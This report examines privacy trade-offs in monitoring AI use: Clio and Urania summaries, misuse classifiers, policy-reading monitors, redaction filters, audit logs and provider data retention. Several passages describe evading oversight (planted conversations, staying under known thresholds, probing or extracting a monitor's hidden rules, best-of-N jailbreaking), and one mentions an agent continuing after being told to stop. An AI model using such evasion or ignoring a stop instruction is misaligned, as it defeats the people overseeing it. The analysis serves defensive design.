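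OpenAI avoids free-text descriptions. According to Annamalai and colleagues, its tool removes personal information, sorts conversations under fixed labels and publishes only results that cover at least 100 users. Fixed labels can't contain secrets copied from a conversation, but they also can't describe uses that nobody anticipated. Describing such uses was one of the main reasons for building Clio. Annamalai and colleagues think planted conversations could still defeat the 100-user minimum, but they haven't tested this.

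### Summaries with a mathematical guarantee

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google, redesigns the process so that differential privacy covers all of it. Urania adds random noise when it chooses cluster centres and when it counts each cluster's members, then drops clusters whose noisy counts are too small. A model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and a second model writes each cluster's description from only the most frequent keywords. Because the second model never sees a conversation, it can't copy a secret from one or follow instructions an attacker planted there.

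The privacy cost of each step adds up:

ε(total) = ε(clusters) + ε(sizes) + ε(keywords)

A higher ε means weaker protection. Building the keyword list from private conversations adds to the total ε, but writing the description doesn't, because it uses only results that already contain noise. In the main experiments, the list and the cluster sizes each add 1 to ε, and the totals below include both. The last column shows how many of the topics found by a simplified Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries.

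| ε for clusters | ε for keywords | Total ε | Topics recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | No limit | No limit | 91% |
| 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% |

Even a total of 5 is a weak privacy guarantee, since one conversation could make a given result up to 148 times as likely. At 17, it could make the result up to 24 million times as likely. On this data, no setting gave both a strong guarantee and a useful picture of what people were doing. A larger dataset should help, because noise distorts large counts less.

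Urania's descriptions were also vaguer. When one user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio filed the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Yet when a language model compared the two tools' summaries, it chose Urania's in 62% to 70% of cases. This is poor evidence of quality, since a model gave both tools an average of less than 1.4 on a separate five-point scale. Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would be more likely to notice the missing detail.

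Liu and colleagues also tried to detect from the summaries whether a dataset of 100 conversations included a particular one about health. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.58 against the simplified Clio and 0.53 against Urania. A weak attack like this can prove little about a tool's privacy, since by this test alone even the simplified Clio hardly leaks.

The planted-conversation attack was a harder test. At ε = 25, the attacker's confident answers were right 15% to 51% of the time against Urania, depending on the models, compared with 100% against Clio. The formal guarantee is almost meaningless at that level, but the noise still gave some protection because it sometimes put an unrelated disease in the description. At ε = 50, the attacker was right 58% to 100% of the time. Urania's guarantee applies to each conversation, not to each user.

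Google has used Urania on real data in a study of what people ask its AI to do with images (*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, 2026). *SHIP* (2026) compares a newer design with Urania and other differentially private tools.

### Finding misuse with Clio

When Anthropic uses Clio for safety, it turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and it can trace results back to accounts. Only a small number of authorised staff may see these results. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, a help page for customers, promises that employees get no access to raw conversations and that Clio never analyses a specific customer's behaviour. That can't be true of the safety runs, so customers need to know which uses of Clio a promise covers. The safety runs also include some traffic from businesses that connect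 to Claude through Anthropic's programming interface, which could include a bank's traffic unless the bank has a zero data retention agreement.

One of these runs produced a cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. Another cluster contained sexually explicit role-play from many accounts that used the same complicated prompt. A third case involved people reselling access to Claude. Tamkin and colleagues point out that simple text matching would have missed several of these cases.

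Clio can also expose errors in the classifiers that flag individual conversations. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning 500,000 conversations were, then compared the average rating in each cluster with the share the classifiers had flagged. The two mostly matched, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they differed, the team found that the classifiers had wrongly flagged job applications, programming questions related to security, and combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

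This comparison uses Claude's ratings as the ground truth. On 200 conversations, those ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with human ratings, which is good but leaves room for error. If Claude and the classifiers overlook the same kind of harm, the comparison won't reveal it. Clio also looks for patterns across many conversations, so it is no help with a single case of extreme misuse.

### When a cluster leads to a ban

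Suppose a freelance marketer copies a keyword prompt from a popular online guide that hundreds of other people use. Clio could put all their conversations in one cluster, which might look like a network of automated accounts. If Anthropic closed her account, she would have trouble defending herself. Her own conversations break no rule, and the evidence against her is their similarity to other people's conversations, which Anthropic has to keep private. Anthropic also keeps the number of clusters secret, because abusers could use it to work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.

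The marketer's main protection is that Anthropic's staff investigate a cluster before acting on it, and they might notice that the accounts share nothing except the prompt. But Tamkin and colleagues don't report how often an investigation clears a suspicious cluster, or what Anthropic tells people whose accounts it closes. Anthropic could at least tell her which rule she is supposed to have broken, over what period, and what kind of pattern led to the decision. She could then point to the online guide without seeing anyone else's conversations.

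The cluster's description could also prejudice the investigators. Anthropic prompts Claude to prefer cluster names that clearly describe harm, and acknowledges in its guidance to researchers that the results sometimes "assume the worst". Claude may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". Investigators would do better to read a sample of the conversations before reading the description.

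Anthropic would also need good records to handle an appeal. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so it couldn't rely on a new run to show why it had suspected the marketer. It would have to keep the original cluster, its list of accounts and the version of the tool, which means storing more data about everyone in the cluster, including people it cleared.

The outside audit did not cover this use of the tool either. The threat model that Anthropic gave the Imperial College team deals with data released to researchers and excludes Anthropic's internal use. The two uses overlap somewhat, because when a research study finds violations, Anthropic's standard practice is to pass the aggregated data to its safeguards team. An auditor could check enforcement by giving a second group of reviewers the evidence from a random sample of closed accounts, without telling them the outcome,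 and counting how often they would also have closed the account.

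## Tests of classifiers, redaction and record-keeping

When a monitor flags a session, somebody may read it, so false positives can violate innocent people's privacy. Suppose 20 of the bank's 100,000 daily sessions are harmful. A monitor that detects 90% of harmful sessions and has a false positive rate of 1% will flag 18 harmful sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 2% of its flags are correct, because harmless sessions outnumber harmful ones by about 5,000 to 1.

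| False positive rate | Harmful sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18 | 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| 0.01% | 18 | 10 | 64% |

The table uses a fixed detection rate of 90%. In practice, an operator usually lowers the false positive rate by making the monitor less sensitive, which also makes it miss more harmful sessions.

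If the bank had 40,000 developers, each would have a harmless session flagged about once every 40 working days at the 1% rate, and once every 400 at 0.1%. The rate also affects how carefully reviewers can check each flag. At five minutes per flag, the reviews would take about 85 hours a day at 1% and 10 hours at 0.1%.

Nian and colleagues report on Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before an agent makes it. Aegis wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, which is close to the rate in the first row, and blocked all 48 attacks in the test. If each call had a 1.2% chance of a false alarm and the errors were independent, about 21% of harmless sessions with 20 calls would contain at least one. Errors probably cluster in certain kinds of session, which would lower that figure, but the bank still needs to know whether a supplier's error rate applies to calls or to sessions. The attack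 test was also too small to rule out a miss rate of several percent, since a program that misses 6% of attacks would still have about a 5% chance of blocking 48 in a row.

### Test scores and live traffic

Many of these tests report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (another name for the detection rate):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

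The F1 score depends heavily on how common harmful sessions are. On a test set in which half the sessions are harmful, the monitor with 90% detection and 1% false positives has a precision of 99% and an F1 of 94%. On the bank's traffic, the same monitor has an F1 of 3.5%. A bank that compares suppliers by F1 should therefore ask for the detection rate and the false positive rate, then do the calculation with its own estimate of the share of sessions that are harmful.

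That estimate is hard to get. The bank can measure precision on live traffic by checking the flagged sessions its reviewers already open, but to measure detection it has to find the sessions the monitor missed. In the example, the monitor missed two, which are among about 99,000 unflagged sessions. A random sample of 1,000 would have a 2% chance of including at least one of them, and reviewers would have to read about 29,000 to have an even chance. The monitor is supposed to protect customers, so no bank could justify reading that many innocent sessions a day to check it.

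The bank could instead plant harmful sessions its own staff have written. If the monitor caught 90 out of 100, the true detection rate for sessions like those would probably lie between 83% and 94%. That range may not apply to real misuse, because staff can plant only the kinds of misuse they have thought of. A real thief may try something else and will change tactics after a block.

### Monitors that read a written policy

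Many classifiers learn their rules from labelled examples, so nobody can read the rules they apply. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, the operator supplies a written policy along with the content to check. The model reasons about how the policy applies to the content before it gives a label. The bank could change a rule by editing a paragraph, and it could show an auditor the exact text the monitor received. Anyone can download the model, which comes in two sizes.

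OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes an unusually strict test. OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model's labels were right for all of them. The larger version scored 46.3% and the smaller 43.6%. OpenAI's internal tool, Safety Reasoner, scored 52.2%, and the general-purpose model GPT-5 Thinking scored 43.2%.

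Monitors with these scores may still judge most individual policies correctly. If the test used ten policies and the errors were independent, a model that was right about each policy 93% of the time would get all ten right only 48% of the time. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so we can't convert 46.3% into accuracy on a single rule. The scores are still a reason for caution if a bank wants one monitor to apply a long rulebook all at once.

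Readable rules may also make a classifier somewhat less accurate. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Because gpt-oss-safeguard is slow and expensive to run, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select the content that its internal version checks.

This arrangement could reduce the bank's false alarms. If a second monitor checked the 1,018 flagged sessions before any person did, confirming 90% of the harmful ones and clearing 95% of the harmless ones, reviewers would see about 16 harmful sessions and 50 harmless ones. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because a harmless session that the first monitor wrongly flagged is more likely than average to be wrongly flagged by the second.

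Newer tests had mixed results. In *BELLS-O* (2026), the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard detected 71% to 99% of harmful examples, depending on the category of harm. The benchmark has only 100 harmful examples per category, so a score of 85% is compatible with a true rate of 77% to 91%. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested other safety models on real posts from the social network Bluesky. The models that can adapt to a written policy still caught most of the harmful posts, but they also tended to flag harmless ones. That is a serious drawback at the bank, where nearly everything is harmless.

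Some developers have built the rules into the model. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares a new tool for reviewing conversations with gpt-oss-safeguard and other models. Most of the other models received a policy with 14 categories, while the new tool received no policy at run time. Its operator can publish a list of categories, but an auditor can only infer the model's actual rules from its decisions.

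### Whether a monitor's reasons explain its decision

A monitor's written reasoning may mislead an engineer who reads it to learn why something was flagged. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain made-up content, including rules that are not in the operator's policy. The company says it did not directly train the reasoning to look a certain way, because it wants to understand how the model reaches its decisions.

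The reasoning is still useful as an argument that a reviewer can check. If the monitor writes that an engineer sent customer data to an unapproved server, the reviewer can check whether the policy forbids this and whether it happened. If both are true, the flag is justified, whatever caused the model to raise it. If the cited rule doesn't exist, the engineer has good grounds to appeal.

An auditor can test what a monitor's decision depended on by changing the input. Suppose a monitor flags a session and the stated reason is that it used an unapproved server. If the monitor still flags the session after the auditor substitutes an approved server, the stated reason was not the whole reason. This test matters most when the auditor suspects bias, for example that the flags correlate with the language an engineer writes in, even though the stated reasons sound legitimate.

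The auditor would have to run each version several times. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) asked three language models to judge 150 requested actions, five times each, at the setting meant to minimise randomness. Depending on the model, the repeated answers agreed only 49% to 71% of the time. These were general-purpose models with a short instruction, so a purpose-built monitor may be more consistent. But if its answers also vary, the operator has to keep the original output for appeals, as with Clio's clusters.

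### Publishing the rules

Publishing a monitor's policy helps honest engineers dispute flags, but it also helps attackers. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for image filters that take written policies, notes that its explicit rules let outsiders audit the labels, but warns that someone could use the benchmark to probe the limits of moderation. It still recommends publishing the policies and the code that applies them, with terms of acceptable use.

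Publishing some rules helps attackers more than publishing others. Publishing a ban on deleting live databases without approval helps them little, because deleting one still requires a command that is visible to the monitor. But a thief who knows that the monitor flags exports of more than 500 customer records an hour can avoid being flagged by staying within that limit. The bank could publish what it forbids and disclose numerical thresholds and the monitor's exact prompt only to an auditor.

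The case for withholding the exact prompt is stronger if the underlying model is public. An attacker with both could practise on a private copy as often as they liked without setting off an alarm. Outside researchers could also use a copy like this to find and report flaws, but the bank can get much of that benefit by giving selected testers access.

A monitor's secret rules can also leak. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make gpt-oss-safeguard reveal its hidden instructions. The larger version passed 99% of the tests and the smaller one 87%. OpenAI ran these tests in a chat setting, where it advises against using the model, and a monitor that returns only a verdict would be harder to exploit. But an insider learns something about the rules from every block, so a patient thief can work them out by trial and error. Honest engineers have no reason to try, so keeping the whole policy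 secret could leave them knowing the least about it.

### Removing personal details

Redaction limits what reviewers see when they open a session. OpenAI released a redaction model, Privacy Filter, on 22 April 2026. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *OpenAI's New Privacy Filter* (2026), the company intends it to redact documents, logs and datasets before anyone stores or shares them. The model is small enough to run on a laptop, so the bank could redact a session before it left the engineer's machine.

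The model labels every token as ordinary text or as one of eight kinds of private information: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Medical conditions aren't on the list, so the filter would leave Elena's cancer diagnosis in place.

*Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter had an F1 of 96.0% on a large set of synthetic text, or 97.4% after the team corrected errors in the test's labels. To find these errors, they used a language model to review passages that the filter had marked as private and the test had not. The model classified about 10,000 of them as private, and human reviewers agreed on all 100 they checked. The team also used the model to review details the filter had missed, but they left those labels unchanged because the model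 agreed with people only 85% of the time. The correction therefore raised precision from 94.0% to 96.8% but hardly changed recall, from 98.0% to 98.1%.

Recall matters more to the people in the text. If the filter catches each detail 98% of the time and its errors are independent, a conversation with ten personal details has about an 18% chance of still containing at least one after filtering.

The filter also relies on nearby words. The team wrote short English examples, some with a phrase such as "my home landline number" just before the private detail and others with no such clue.

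| Kind of detail | Recall with a clue just before | Recall with no clue |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 100% | 96% |
| Name | 99% | 89% |
| Phone number | 92% | 32% |
| Date | 89% | 22% |
| Password or other secret | 71% | 36% |
| Address | 41% | 21% |
| All eight kinds | 86% | 58% |

This is a problem for the bank, because a database query often returns rows of values with the column names far above them or missing. The filter did better on a public collection of computer code, where it found 96.5% of the secrets, measured by token, but about a quarter of what it marked was not secret.

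De Bourcy and colleagues warn that the filter may miss uncommon names, regional naming customs and initials, and may do worse in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. Their own multilingual tests, again on synthetic text, found moderate losses, with recall of 93% in Portuguese, 89% in Russian, 86% in Arabic and 80% in Hausa.

In an outside test reported in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) ran the model on 32 benchmarks without extra training, and its performance varied widely. The F1 score was 0.86 on one synthetic set and 0.46 on synthetic medical text. Averaged over several benchmarks, F1 was 0.78 for email addresses and 0.40 for people's names. On a general test of finding names, it was 0.40 in English, 0.04 in Persian and 0.03 in Ukrainian.

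Some of these scores are low partly because the tests don't match what the filter is meant to remove. The medical benchmark counts only details about the person asking the question, so the filter lost points for removing details about other people. The general name test counts the names of public figures as well as private people, although the filter is supposed to leave public figures alone. But the test does this in every language, so this can't explain why the filter did so much worse in Ukrainian than in English. A bank with Ukrainian customers should test the filter on its own text before relying on it.

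Results on real documents are also worse than the headline score suggests. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) tested redaction on narratives from criminal cases and found that Privacy Filter missed at least one name in 66.6% of them. The paper compared Privacy Filter with its authors' own tool, which they had improved partly on the same sample. Its measure is also stricter than recall. If a narrative mentions names 20 times and a filter catches each mention 95% of the time, the filter will still miss at least one mention in 64% of such narratives. The stricter measure is still the right one for the people named, because one missed mention is enough to reveal a name.

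Logs seem especially difficult to redact. In *RedactionBench* (2026), Privacy Filter had a mean score of 0.62 on code but 0.23 on logs, and competing models also did badly on logs. The filter also sometimes flags harmless strings, such as hashes, as secrets. If the bank ran it over finished audit records, it could delete the hashes that make them tamper-evident. It would be safer to redact the content first and add the hashes afterwards.

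De Bourcy and colleagues say the filter aids data minimisation but doesn't guarantee anonymity. It improves quickly when trained on local examples. On a synthetic set of medical and legal questions, its F1 rose from 55% to 96% after training on a tenth of the available examples. To train it this way, the bank would need people to read and label some of its real sessions.

### Contractors who read ChatGPT conversations

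*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, September 2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, some of which contained sensitive personal information. The contractors rate ChatGPT's replies so that OpenAI can improve them, for example by making the chatbot less inclined to flatter its users. Their job is not to monitor safety or look for users who break the rules.

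The case still matters for oversight tools because it involves the same redaction model. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it runs Privacy Filter over the text before contractors read it. The contractors don't see usernames, but OpenAI acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can get through. This confirms that redaction fails in live use as well as in tests, though the prompts the reporters saw can't show how often.

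The contractors could also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembered about the user, which sometimes showed what the person had used the chatbot for before and roughly where they lived. Neither detail identifies anyone on its own, but together with the conversation they might. A monitor that reads an engineer's past sessions for context creates the same risk, because the people who review its flags could identify the engineer.

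404 Media, which published the story, asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI did not answer, but pointed to a help page after publication. Constantin argues that redaction would not excuse a failure to tell users. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company's duty to inform people applies when it collects their data, whether or not a later recipient can identify them. On that reading, the bank has to tell its engineers that people may read their sessions, even if reviewers see only redacted text.

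### The cost of keeping audit records

Detailed audit records add little delay. Aegis, the program that checks tool calls, also writes a signed, hash-chained record of each one. Nian and colleagues report that checking and recording together added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so an engineer wouldn't notice the added delay.

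Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of 48 microseconds per event for their recorder. The two figures aren't comparable, because the longer one includes sending the call to the checking program, classifying it and applying the policy. The recorder was slower at the end of each batch of 100 events, when sealing and signing the batch could take about 30 milliseconds.

Each event took 512 bytes, compared with 272 in a plain log. If the bank's sessions averaged 50 events, the records would total 2.6 gigabytes a day and about 470 gigabytes in six months, which is cheap to store. Real records would probably be larger, because one command can return thousands of lines. The test's events were all invented except for 38 from a coding agent, which included no human approvals.

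With all its layers switched on, the recorder also caught all the tampering the team tried, with no false alarms, as its design should ensure. The team also tested searches of the records, which has more to do with privacy. They planted an incident and looked for the moment when a safety rule had evaluated the harmful action. A text search of the plain log returned the right entry and 78 irrelevant ones, while a search of the structured records returned only the right entry. An investigator with the plain log would have opened the irrelevant entries too, and some of those could contain other people's data. The team wrote both the incident and the searches, so a real investigator might see a smaller difference.

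### Records lost under load

Neither of those studies tested whether records go missing when many agents write at once. Nian and colleagues' calls came one after another, and Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their goals.

Jing tested a system that puts three components between an agent and the computer: a policy check, a separate program that carries out approved actions, and an auditor. When actions came one at a time, the log was complete, with every decision, execution, receipt and closing entry. When several processes wrote to the log at the same time, it lost 9.66% of the records with two writers, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight. Some of the surviving lines were damaged.

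An ordinary programming fault caused the losses. Jing applied an ordinary fix, making each process lock the file before writing and confirm that the record had reached the disk. The program then lost no records in five repeat tests with up to eight writers, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. The loss rates come from one small program on one Windows computer, so they don't predict what would happen at the bank. They do show that a log can pass a test with one writer and still lose nearly a third of its records with more writers.

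Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid collisions by sending every event through a single writer. At the speeds they measured, one writer could handle roughly 3,000 events a second, even if it stopped to seal each batch. The bank's five million daily events average about 60 a second, so capacity shouldn't be a problem. But if the writer fails, the agents' actions will go unrecorded until somebody notices, unless the bank also stops the agents from acting.

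Lost records can be hard to notice. The program that read Jing's log skipped damaged lines without a warning, so a user would have seen a shorter log that looked normal. Jing addressed this with a separate check that counts damaged lines, but it can't count records that never reached the file. To make those detectable, each agent could number its events and report its latest number to the bank's gateway, so that an auditor could spot a gap.

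A complete log also has to stay searchable. When Jing's log had 50,000 lines, finding the oldest record took 676 milliseconds. A faster method cut this to 228 milliseconds, and newly written records took less than a millisecond to find. But the bank would produce 50,000 events in less than 15 minutes. If search time kept growing in proportion to the log's size, even the faster method would take over 20 seconds to find the oldest record in one day's log, and more than an hour in six months' logs. The bank would need an indexed database, and its security team would have to protect the index as carefully as the log, because the index would make one person's records quick to find.

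## How deployed monitoring handles customer data

A bank can design its own logs, but its AI provider usually keeps logs too. Providers store customers' prompts and responses for a few weeks to search them for misuse. In 2026, Anthropic required this storage for its most capable models, while OpenAI offered to do without it. Both companies ended up designing monitors that read data from storage the customer controls.

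### Thirty days by default

Businesses usually connect to OpenAI's models through its API, which lets their own software send requests. According to its rules for developers, OpenAI logs this use by default and keeps the logs for up to 30 days. The logs may contain prompts, responses and data derived from them, such as a classifier's verdicts. OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. In 2025, for example, a US court ordered it to preserve logs it would otherwise have deleted.

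A customer can apply to have its content left out of these logs. If OpenAI approves, the customer picks one of two settings. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps prompts and responses out of the abuse logs but still lets the customer use features that store data for other reasons. Zero data retention (ZDR) does the same and also turns off storage in the two main ways of sending a request, even if the customer's software is set to use it. In return, the customer becomes responsible for making sure its users follow OpenAI's policies.

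Even under a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, what OpenAI keeps depends on which features the customer uses. Uploaded files, batch jobs and OpenAI's hosted agents don't qualify for ZDR, and OpenAI may keep their data until the customer deletes it. Features that do qualify can still involve brief storage. If a response runs in the background, OpenAI stores it for about ten minutes so that the customer can collect it. It may also keep encrypted intermediate calculations for up to 24 hours to save work on repeated prompts. A bank that has signed a ZDR agreement should therefore check which features its engineers' tools use.

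### What a check on single requests misses

Suppose a thief steals an engineer's login at the bank. On Monday the thief asks the coding agent which internal systems the payments server talks to. On Thursday the thief asks for a script that tries a list of passwords on a login page, supposedly to test the bank's defences. A week later the thief asks for a script that compresses a folder and uploads it. Engineers make requests like these all the time, so a monitor that checks each one separately and keeps no record of it is unlikely to flag them. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes a similar case, in which requests that look like ordinary research turn out to be a cyberattack when read together.

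Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. If each variation had a 0.5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, an attacker who sent 500 would succeed about 92% of the time. OpenAI also describes a risk from the agent itself, which may carry on with a task after the user has told it to stop. A monitor can't recognise this without seeing the earlier instruction.

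A provider could do some of this without storing conversations. For example, it could catch the best-of-N attacker by counting how many of an account's requests its classifier blocks. But counting doesn't help against the thief at the bank, whose requests all go through, and it works badly against an attacker who spreads the attempts over many accounts. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, argues in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. That seems hard to dispute, but the companies disagreed about how much the system has to retain and who should keep it.

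At least one real case of misuse was visible only across conversations: the network of accounts that Clio found writing search-engine keywords. It is much less clear how common such cases are among business customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports "substantial evidence" of attempted misuse, including cases involving stolen customer credentials, but gives no figures for how many attacks the company caught only because it had kept the data.

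Anthropic also doesn't explain why it chose 30 days. If an attacker waits 20 days between steps, a 30-day window contains at most two of them. A longer window would catch more slow attacks, but it would also expose more of everyone else's data.

### Anthropic's rule and the reaction to it

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic started to require data retention for what it calls covered models, which it considers much more capable than earlier models and more dangerous if misused. The first were Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use, and Claude Fable 5, a generally available version of the same underlying model with extra safeguards. Anthropic keeps prompts and responses from these models for 30 days and then deletes them automatically, unless its safety systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them.

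The rule changed nothing for most users, because Anthropic already kept their data. It affected organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), including those that reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. They could either turn on retention in a separate workspace for the new models or stay with older models and keep ZDR.

*While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an adviser to companies who says many of them had an "almost allergic reaction". He spoke anonymously because his company works closely with Anthropic. That relationship gave him little reason to exaggerate the anger, but he is only one source. A month later, the chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir, which both sell their own AI products, warned companies that AI labs might absorb their know-how. That is a different risk from keeping data for safety checks, which a provider can do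 without training on the data. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they don't train on business customers' data without permission.

Some companies started to look at open models, which they can run on their own machines. That removes the provider's access but also its monitoring, and the company may have to settle for a less capable model. Rob Gregory, chief information security officer of the cybersecurity firm Optiv, describes this to Forlini as "trading control for responsibility".

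OpenAI previewed its alternative, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. The system would look for patterns across interactions while the customer kept the data. Axios contrasted it directly with Anthropic's rule, and OpenAI's announcement mentions unnamed "frontier-model deployments" that require customers to let a provider keep sensitive content.

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September, less than two weeks later, but it was not simply responding to OpenAI. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that Anthropic had already spent months on the problem with eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, an industry group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks. The group's questions included who holds the data and the keys, what automated review can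 see, and when a human may look.

OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing in phases on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a guide by the AI consultancy Convective. In Gogia's summary of the August dispute, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold only the alert. Anthropic moved most of the way to OpenAI's position with its September plan.

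### What applies in December 2026

The 30-day rule is still Anthropic's default for covered models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six: Fable and Mythos, each in versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2. In late November, the document still described Enterprise Frontier Safeguards as a system that Anthropic was introducing in phases from autumn 2026.

Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with ZDR for internal business applications. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check this traffic, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement. Anthropic justified the June rule by saying it needed stored data to find the most sophisticated misuse, yet it now lets some customers use the same models without storing any. It may consider the risk acceptable because it knows who these customers are and because strangers can't reach their internal tools. But that reasoning might also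 have justified the same exception in June.

In late November, OpenAI's rules offered approved customers Zero Data Retention (ZDR) with Private Safety Processing if they set up their own storage. But OpenAI can make particular models ineligible for ZDR for particular customers after notifying them in writing. One possible replacement is Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, formerly called "Eyes Off". Under this option, OpenAI keeps the customer's content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, and its staff may not read them unless the law requires it.

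This makes the difference between the two companies smaller than it looked in August. A bank that chooses OpenAI because of ZDR could later find that the model it wants is available only with data retention. The bank should also check who would hold the encryption keys. In August, OpenAI said it was developing storage on its own infrastructure with keys that the customer controls, but in its rules for Private Retention it promises only that the logs are encrypted.

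### One theft under three designs

The thief's requests leave different traces under each design. Under Anthropic's standard rule, all of them are stored, along with everything else the engineers do. If the bank's agent ran on a covered model, at 100,000 sessions a day, about 3 million sessions would be in storage at any time. Anthropic's automated systems search this material. If they flag the thief's sessions, one of a small group of approved reviewers can open them, and a log records the access. Anthropic can then see what the thief asked for and decide what to do.

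OpenAI's system stores less. It selects interactions that a classifier refers or a sampling policy picks. Suppose the thief makes 20 requests and the classifier refers none of them. If the policy samples 1% of requests at random, there is a 1.7% chance that it picks at least two of the 20, the minimum for seeing any pattern. If it samples 10%, the chance is 61%. The system's ability to catch a careful attacker therefore depends heavily on the sampling rate and on how readily the classifier refers borderline requests.

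Convective describes the next steps from OpenAI's implementation guide. The system encrypts the selected prompt and response and writes them to the bank's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft, with an expiry date 30 days later. The bank has to make sure its own deletion rules don't remove them sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to each record's location, but no copy.

OpenAI's software has to decrypt the records to look for patterns in them. If the bank has turned on customer-managed keys, OpenAI can't decrypt them with its own key alone. Systems like this usually encrypt each record with a separate random key, then encrypt that key with a master key that the bank controls through its cloud company's key service. To read a record, software has to send the service a request to unlock the record's key. The service logs each request, so the bank can see when its data was opened, and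 the bank can block further requests by withdrawing permission. But the bank can't control what the software does with the text after decrypting it, and withdrawing permission would also stop the monitoring.

If OpenAI's software recognises the theft, the bank receives the full alert, while OpenAI's staff see only the alert's category and severity, which they can use to decide on enforcement. If OpenAI restricts the bank's account, the bank can investigate with its own records and choose which to share in an appeal.

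Anthropic's new system analyses a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and for signs of stolen credentials, so it is meant to catch cases like the theft. The bank can keep the data in its own account at Amazon, Google or Microsoft under its own keys. The system sends flags directly to the bank, whose staff investigate them.

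Customer storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options that each customer has to turn on. A bank that turned on only customer storage would keep its own logs, but Anthropic's staff might still be able to read a flagged conversation.

| | Anthropic's standard rule for covered models | OpenAI's ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with all options on |
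|---|---|---|---|
| What goes into storage | All prompts and responses | Interactions that a classifier refers, plus a sample | A rolling window of activity |
| Where | Anthropic's systems or the cloud platform | The customer's storage | The customer's cloud account |
| For how long | At least 30 days | 30 days | Anthropic's announcement gives no length |
| Who holds the keys | The provider, with customer-managed keys as an option for eligible customers | OpenAI's key is not enough if the customer adds its own | The customer |
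| What reads the data | Anthropic's software, then approved staff after a flag | OpenAI's software | Anthropic's software |
| Who investigates a flag | Anthropic | The customer | The customer |
| What the provider's staff see | Flagged conversations | Category and severity | No content; the announcement doesn't specify whether they see the flag |
| How the customer can contest a decision | The retention rules give no procedure | It can share its records with OpenAI | The announcement gives no procedure |

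The bank's retention policy also has to cover up to 30 days of extra encrypted records that the bank now holds. Under ZDR, it might have assumed that no record of these sessions existed outside its own logs. If a mortgage customer asks the bank to erase her data, OpenAI's system requires the bank to keep the record until it expires. The GDPR normally gives the bank up to a month to act on her request, so the record should expire around the deadline. But the GDPR also forbids undue delay, and the bank would have to explain why it waited.

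### When the provider keeps or reads the data anyway

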